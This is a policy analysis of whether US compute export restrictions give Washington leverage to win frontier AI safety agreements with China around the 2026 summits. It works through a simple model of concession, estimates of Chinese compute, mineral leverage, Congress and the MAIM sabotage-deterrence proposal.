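This time China has announced a technology restriction before the talks. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a preview on a German investor site, reports that from 29 December exporters will need permission to sell certain walking and wheeled robots abroad, along with key parts and software. Limits on some AI and biotechnology products may follow, and the preview cites Reuters for the planned AI limits. It doesn't link the controls to the American chip rule, and China may just want to protect an industry in which it leads. But the controls start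 two weeks after the summit, so the leaders have time to bargain over them before they do much damage, as happened with China's rare-earth controls at Busan.

Several US departments jointly warned American companies that new Chinese regulations could expose them to asset seizures if they complied with US sanctions or export controls. The advisory included no new penalties. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and asked it to stop its unilateral restrictions, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported.

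The leaders will also have to deal with the trade truce, most of which expires on 10 January. Washington says China isn't supplying rare earths as promised. The MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, has become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would probably treat such restrictions as "a pretty big red line".

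### September and November compared

The AI talks produced more in September, when Washington kept chip controls out of the discussion, than in November, when it had just tightened them. In September the two governments created a channel and a dialogue. In November they agreed on a principle, which they described differently. The tighter controls may have made China less willing to cooperate, but there are many other explanations.

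The meetings themselves were very different. Xi's visit to Washington lasted three days, and officials had spent the previous weekend preparing the AI proposal. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an afternoon on the sidelines of a larger summit, with another one less than four weeks away. The two sides had also just agreed on the easiest steps, including a hotline, which left less to announce in Shenzhen.

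The Nvidia scandal is a particular problem for the comparison, because it may have caused both the rule and the weaker result. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the prospects for AI safety talks had probably narrowed since the scandal, and that Chinese officials no longer knew whom to deal with in Washington. If so, talks might have suffered just as much without the rule.

Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. The loss made his promises less valuable to Beijing, but it also gave him more reason to want a friendly summit. James Chen of Tamkang University thought Xi had given him one because Trump "desperately needed a win".

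China's restraint after the rule has other explanations. China would lose American tariff relief if the truce collapsed. Xi was hosting the summit, and he is preparing for a party congress in 2027, where he is expected to seek a fourth term. These are good reasons to avoid a fight in November, even if the rule made him much less willing to concede anything later. They could also explain his warm welcome for Trump, so the welcome isn't evidence that the rule worked.

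China was also under pressure in September. The older chip controls were in force, both sides could restore penalties they had suspended, and Washington had refused to discuss the controls. Comparing the two months could at most show the effect of adding a restriction to existing ones. It couldn't show the effect of a compellent threat, because Washington demanded nothing from China in return for lifting the rule.

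The 2024 cases are also inconclusive. The Geneva dialogue followed new American measures and produced no agreement, which fits the theory that such measures do harm. But the order to TSMC came closer in time to the Lima summit than the Huawei decision did to Geneva, and Lima produced the more specific statement on human control. Washington sent the TSMC order by letter, which may have helped, or Biden may have wanted one last agreement with Xi before leaving office.

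## Could an announced compute restriction make an agreement on frontier AI more likely?

A compute restriction limits a country's access to advanced AI chips, or to computing power rented from data centres that hold them. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could be anything from a hotline to a cap on the size of the models either country may train. A restriction can push Beijing towards such an agreement only if Beijing thinks agreeing would get it more compute or keep it from losing some.

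### Restrictions with and without a way out

If the United States declares a control non-negotiable and China believes it, China loses the compute whether or not it signs anything. The chance of the penalty after conceding (*q*) then equals the chance after refusing (*p*), so the left side of the concession condition, (*p* − *q*) × *c*, is zero. The control may still serve its purpose, such as keeping Chinese companies from training models in Malaysia, but it gives China no reason to accept a safety measure.

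Washington could use the licensing process in the November 2026 rule on remote access to offer China a way out of the restriction. Data centres can apply for licences to serve Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department will review the applications case by case. But the rule states no factors for these decisions, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out. At present, a Chinese official can't tell what, if anything, Beijing could do to get more licences approved. If Commerce announced that it would approve more rented capacity once China let outside experts test its strongest models, that would lower *q* and turn the restriction into leverage.

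The affiliates rule of September 2025 also came without terms, yet it became part of the Busan truce a month later. Four days before the Busan summit, Bessent said there had been "no changes" in American export controls, according to Bloomberg's *China Analysts Expect US to Ease Export Curbs for Magnet Relief* (2025). Washington suspended the rule but did not rescind it, as National Law Review's *White House Suspends BIS Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) stresses, so each government kept something it could bring back if the other broke the deal. Like the return of the H20, the suspension makes it harder to convince Beijing that any chip control is permanent. This is a problem for American officials if they want the controls to last, but an advantage if they want leverage.

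The 2025 deal exchanged trade restrictions for other trade restrictions, so it doesn't show that offering access to compute can secure AI safety measures. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the deal also rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. Each side has since accused the other of not keeping to what they agreed. Whoever is right, Beijing now has some reason to expect new restrictions even when it thinks it is cooperating, which raises *q* for any later offer.

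### How much compute could China lose?

The harm from the penalty, *c*, depends on how much of China's compute comes from sources that Washington can cut off. The table shows estimates from the Institute for Progress, which wants tighter controls, and from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Estimate | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, current supply | Nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
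| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027, made before the rule | Nearly a third | 7% |
| ChinaTalk, all compute, November 2026 | About a fifth | Not given |
| ChinaTalk, compute usable for training the most advanced models | About a third | Not given |

*America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the Institute for Progress's current figures. ChinaTalk's two figures differ because training a leading model takes a large cluster, and rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk puts rented frontier compute at roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

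All these numbers are rough. In April ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all compute was rented, then cut that to a fifth using a new model. Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025.

The estimates are compatible with TrendForce's forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. TrendForce's forecast covers one year's sales inside China, while the Institute for Progress counts all the chips Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones. The institute forecasts that American-designed chips will still provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

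In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half of it would mean a delay of five or six months. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less, because Chinese developers can also learn from the outputs of American models.

Two start-ups, Beijing-based Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot, would lose far more than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have profitable businesses to fall back on. Zhipu may not release its next flagship model until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Moonshot could go from a major release every six months to one in more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

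Chinese chipmakers may gain from the rule. On 17 November Zhipu's shares fell 6.8%, while those of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. The Chinese government has wanted to end its dependence on American chips for years, so it may not see the rule as a pure loss. In that case *c* is smaller for the government, which does the negotiating, than for the country's AI labs.

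Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 also seems to suggest that *c* is low, but Chinese companies wanted the chip. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have added about as much compute as China rents in total.

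So weak demand in China was largely the result of government policy, which Beijing could change now that its companies may lose their rented chips. If it did, permission to buy H200s would be worth a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and uses this as an argument against selling them. Compute is therefore difficult to offer as a reward, because an offer large enough to tempt Beijing would also defeat the purpose of the controls.

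### What a target does with a warning

A threat has to leave the target time to comply, and the target can use that time to prepare for the penalty instead. It can buy chips before the deadline, order from domestic suppliers and adapt its software to their products. The penalty then does it less harm, so *c* falls.

Chinese companies had plenty of warning that the United States might restrict remote access to chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House passed a bill on it during the Biden administration, and Biden's AI Diffusion Rule included some limits on cloud access, though the second Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly used the past few years to build up large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips.

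Chinese companies also rented more computing capacity. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Stockpiling chips lowers *c* because they keep working after the supply stops, but renting raises *c* because Washington can put pressure on the landlord. Companies that responded to the earlier chip controls by signing five- to seven-year leases in Southeast Asia therefore made themselves more vulnerable to further controls.

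Domestic substitutes take longer. In June 2026 Beijing was drafting a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres, with 80% of the chips made in China (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). Since the November rule, Tencent has considered moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The Institute for Progress had expected Huawei to have no chip matching the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be ready in the first quarter of that year, three quarters ahead of schedule.

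Even good chips are of limited help if Huawei can't make enough of them. The Institute for Progress expected China's AI chip output in 2026 to be only 1–2% of American output. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to supply the fast memory these chips need, can use only about a fifth of what it makes. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

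Meanwhile, China needs more compute every year, so the Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the shortage will worsen. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said his company's shortfall could grow over the next two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s. So *c* may well rise through 2027 before substitutes start to bring it down. It would fall sooner if Washington enforced the rule loosely, since Chinese companies could then keep renting while their suppliers caught up.

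### An example

Suppose the United States offers to suspend a compute restriction if China accepts inspections of its largest training runs. The numbers in this example are invented. China puts the chance of the restriction at 0.8 if it refuses (*p*) and 0.2 if it agrees (*q*). It rates the harm from losing the compute at 6 (*c*) and the harm from the inspections at 3 (*v*), and it expects no further demands (*f* = 0). The left side of the condition is then (0.8 − 0.2) × 6 = 3.6.

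| Situation | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding is embarrassing (*h* = 1) | 3.6 | 4 | China refuses |
| Yielding is not embarrassing (*h* = 0) | 3.6 | 3 | China accepts |
| *h* = 0, but stockpiles have cut *c* to 4.5 | 2.7 | 3 | China refuses |
| *h* = 0, but the restriction stays whatever China does (*q* = 0.8) | 0 | 3 | China refuses |

For the restriction to work, Washington has to offer relief in a way that lets Beijing save face, and do so before China has adapted. Even then, Beijing would be only 0.6 better off accepting than refusing, so it would refuse if it expected the inspectors to make further demands that left it worse off by 1.

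Announcing the restriction just before a summit makes *h* larger, because everyone will see anything Beijing signs at the summit as a response to the restriction. The publicity might raise *p* in return, but *p* is already high once a measure is in force.

### Measures both sides already want

Some safety measures would benefit China even if Washington offered nothing in return, so *v* is below zero for them. Suppose a hotline for AI accidents is worth 1 to Beijing, so *v* = −1. If there is no threat and signing is not embarrassing, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is −1, so China accepts.

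Suppose Washington announces a permanent chip restriction three days before the summit, and signing anything there would cost Xi 2 at home. The right side rises to 1 while the left side stays at 0, so China refuses a hotline it wanted. If Washington would lift the restriction in return for a signature, that might outweigh the embarrassment, but China would have signed without the threat. When both countries already want a measure, a threat either leaves the result unchanged or prevents the agreement.

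In 2026, the announced restriction doesn't seem to have done much harm to the talks. Bessent said the leaders still agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, even though the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Endorsing that principle required little of either government. Putting an agreement into practice is harder, even without a threat. Shortly before the summit, Daily Sabah reported that the AI incident mechanism discussed in September was still not operating, and none of its sources explained why.

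A limit on training frontier models is different because each government might prefer that both stop at some level, but would like even better to continue while the other stops. *v* is then negative only if China trusts the United States to keep to the limit as well. Being able to check each other's data centres would help create that trust, but more pressure on China would not.

The effect of a compute restriction also depends on the type of limit under negotiation. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. An equal cap on the size of training runs would probably constrain American companies first, so it could suit Beijing. A freeze that kept each country at its present level would preserve China's disadvantage. A compute restriction that widens the gap makes the equal cap more attractive to Beijing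 and the freeze less so, and it likely has the opposite effect on Washington's preferences.

### Minerals and Congress

China can respond to a compute restriction by restricting mineral exports. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient but had "many options".

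This leverage affects both probabilities in the concession condition. If Beijing can force Washington to lift a chip restriction by cutting off minerals, it has less need to accept inspections, so *p* falls. Beijing can also cut off minerals to punish Washington for breaking a promise, which lowers *q*. The consultancy Hutong Research anticipated both uses in October 2025, when it predicted that Beijing would treat its delayed rare-earth controls as "leverage and insurance against US backtracking".

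Either effect could be larger. In the example, if minerals cut *p* from 0.8 to 0.7 and *q* from 0.2 to 0.05, the left side rises from 3.6 to 3.9 and an agreement becomes slightly easier. If *p* falls to 0.5 instead, with *q* still at 0.05, the left side falls to 2.7 and China refuses. The Busan truce looks more like the second case, because China used minerals to get relief from a chip control and gave nothing on AI.

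Congress mostly affects *q*. The Commerce Department issued the remote access rule without needing a vote in Congress, so the president can have it suspended. He could suspend a restriction written into law only if the law let him. He could veto such a law, but restrictions are often included in the annual defence bill, as the MATCH Act is now, and presidents are reluctant to veto that bill. Another proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales.

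Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump's room to deliver what he promised "has declined after the midterms". Chinese officials who share this view will doubt that he can deliver any compute he offers, even if the offer is sincere. Getting Congress to approve the offer would make it more credible, but few members of either party want to be seen giving China chips.

Washington could reduce this problem by choosing the right kind of relief. Chips that Nvidia has delivered to China are nearly impossible to take back, so Beijing needn't worry about what the next Congress does, but Washington loses its leverage once they arrive. Washington could instead let China rent chips, extending access a few months at a time while China carries out its side of the deal. That suits an agreement in stages, although Washington could change its mind at each renewal.

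### What are the controls for?

People who disagree about compute restrictions often disagree about what they are supposed to achieve.

Some American officials have treated compute restrictions as bargaining chips, as Bessent did in his July 2025 account of the H20 controls. Chinese negotiators took a similar view in 2024 when they linked AI safety to chip controls. Using restrictions this way is attractive because *q* can fall below *p*, but it encourages the other side to create bargaining chips of its own, as China did with rare earths.

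Greer did the opposite in September 2026 by taking national security controls "off the table", and China has since kept its dispute over the November rule separate from the trade truce. Keeping the issues separate gives up leverage, but it protects measures that both sides want, and with *v* below zero, little leverage is needed. It would help much less with a limit on training, which would require Beijing to give up something valuable.

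Some also argue that controls help safety without giving Beijing any reason to concede. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants tighter controls so that democracies can build a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, argues that China's dependence on American chips weakens the claim that the United States can't risk slowing down. On this view, the restriction makes Washington less afraid of being overtaken, so it might agree to limits on American companies.

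The United States might also use its lead to develop AI faster. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and a chip restriction wouldn't require them to slow down. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The Chinese government describes the controls as an obstacle to cooperation. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" on AI, according to The Korea Times. In November, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that Washington was "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries". Beijing would say this whether or not the controls affected its willingness to cooperate, and it agreed to the September dialogue with most of them in force. The argument is stronger for new controls,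 because each one makes it look more likely that Washington wants to hold China back permanently, and a government that believes this will expect a safety agreement to have the same purpose.

Other researchers want compute limits to enforce a treaty. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would cap the size of training runs and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The limits would apply to both countries, and a country that broke them could lose access to chips. This arrangement fits the concession condition best because the penalty depends directly on what the target does.

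Enforcing a treaty on frontier AI depends on knowing where the chips are. Official counts miss smuggled chips, and Washington can't withhold chips that Huawei makes. A rule that drives Chinese companies out of data centres in Johor, Malaysia, may make a later treaty harder to enforce. The operator of a data centre there knows how much compute each customer rents and can switch it off. If the same work moves to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, outsiders can monitor it only with Beijing's permission.

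### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a much harsher threat than an export control. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that tries to dominate the others through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

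"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that something like mutual deterrence between states already exists in AI, because large AI projects are easy to damage. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

The threat is mostly deterrent, because it is meant to keep a state from making a bid for dominance. A government that holds back doesn't have to yield publicly, so *h* should be small. It should be larger if a rival demands that the government halt a project already under way. Because the United States is ahead, MAIM is at least as much a threat by China against the United States as the reverse, whereas chip restrictions give leverage mainly to Washington.

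Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. They could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake ordinary progress for a dangerous project. Missed projects lower *p* and false alarms raise *q*. If a racing state had a 70% chance of being sabotaged and a restrained one a 40% chance, restraint would reduce the risk of sabotage by only 30 percentage points. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are easy to spy on and that deterrence doesn't require perfect information. Their claim about spying is plausible for a huge data centre but less so for a new algorithm.

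Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised other doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), including the risk that sabotage between nuclear powers would escalate. Sabotage may also only delay a project, and a state can prepare for it by spreading its chips over more sites or putting them underground, much as a target of export controls builds up a stockpile. Supporters can answer that a delay leaves time to negotiate, and that fear of escalation helps make a state hold back.

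MAIM and compute restrictions could also work against each other. A country that expects to lose the race because it can't get chips has more reason to sabotage the leader than one that expects to keep up. Inspections would reduce that danger by letting the leader show that it wasn't seeking dominance. But both governments would first have to agree to inspections, and the threat of compute restrictions was supposed to produce that kind of agreement.
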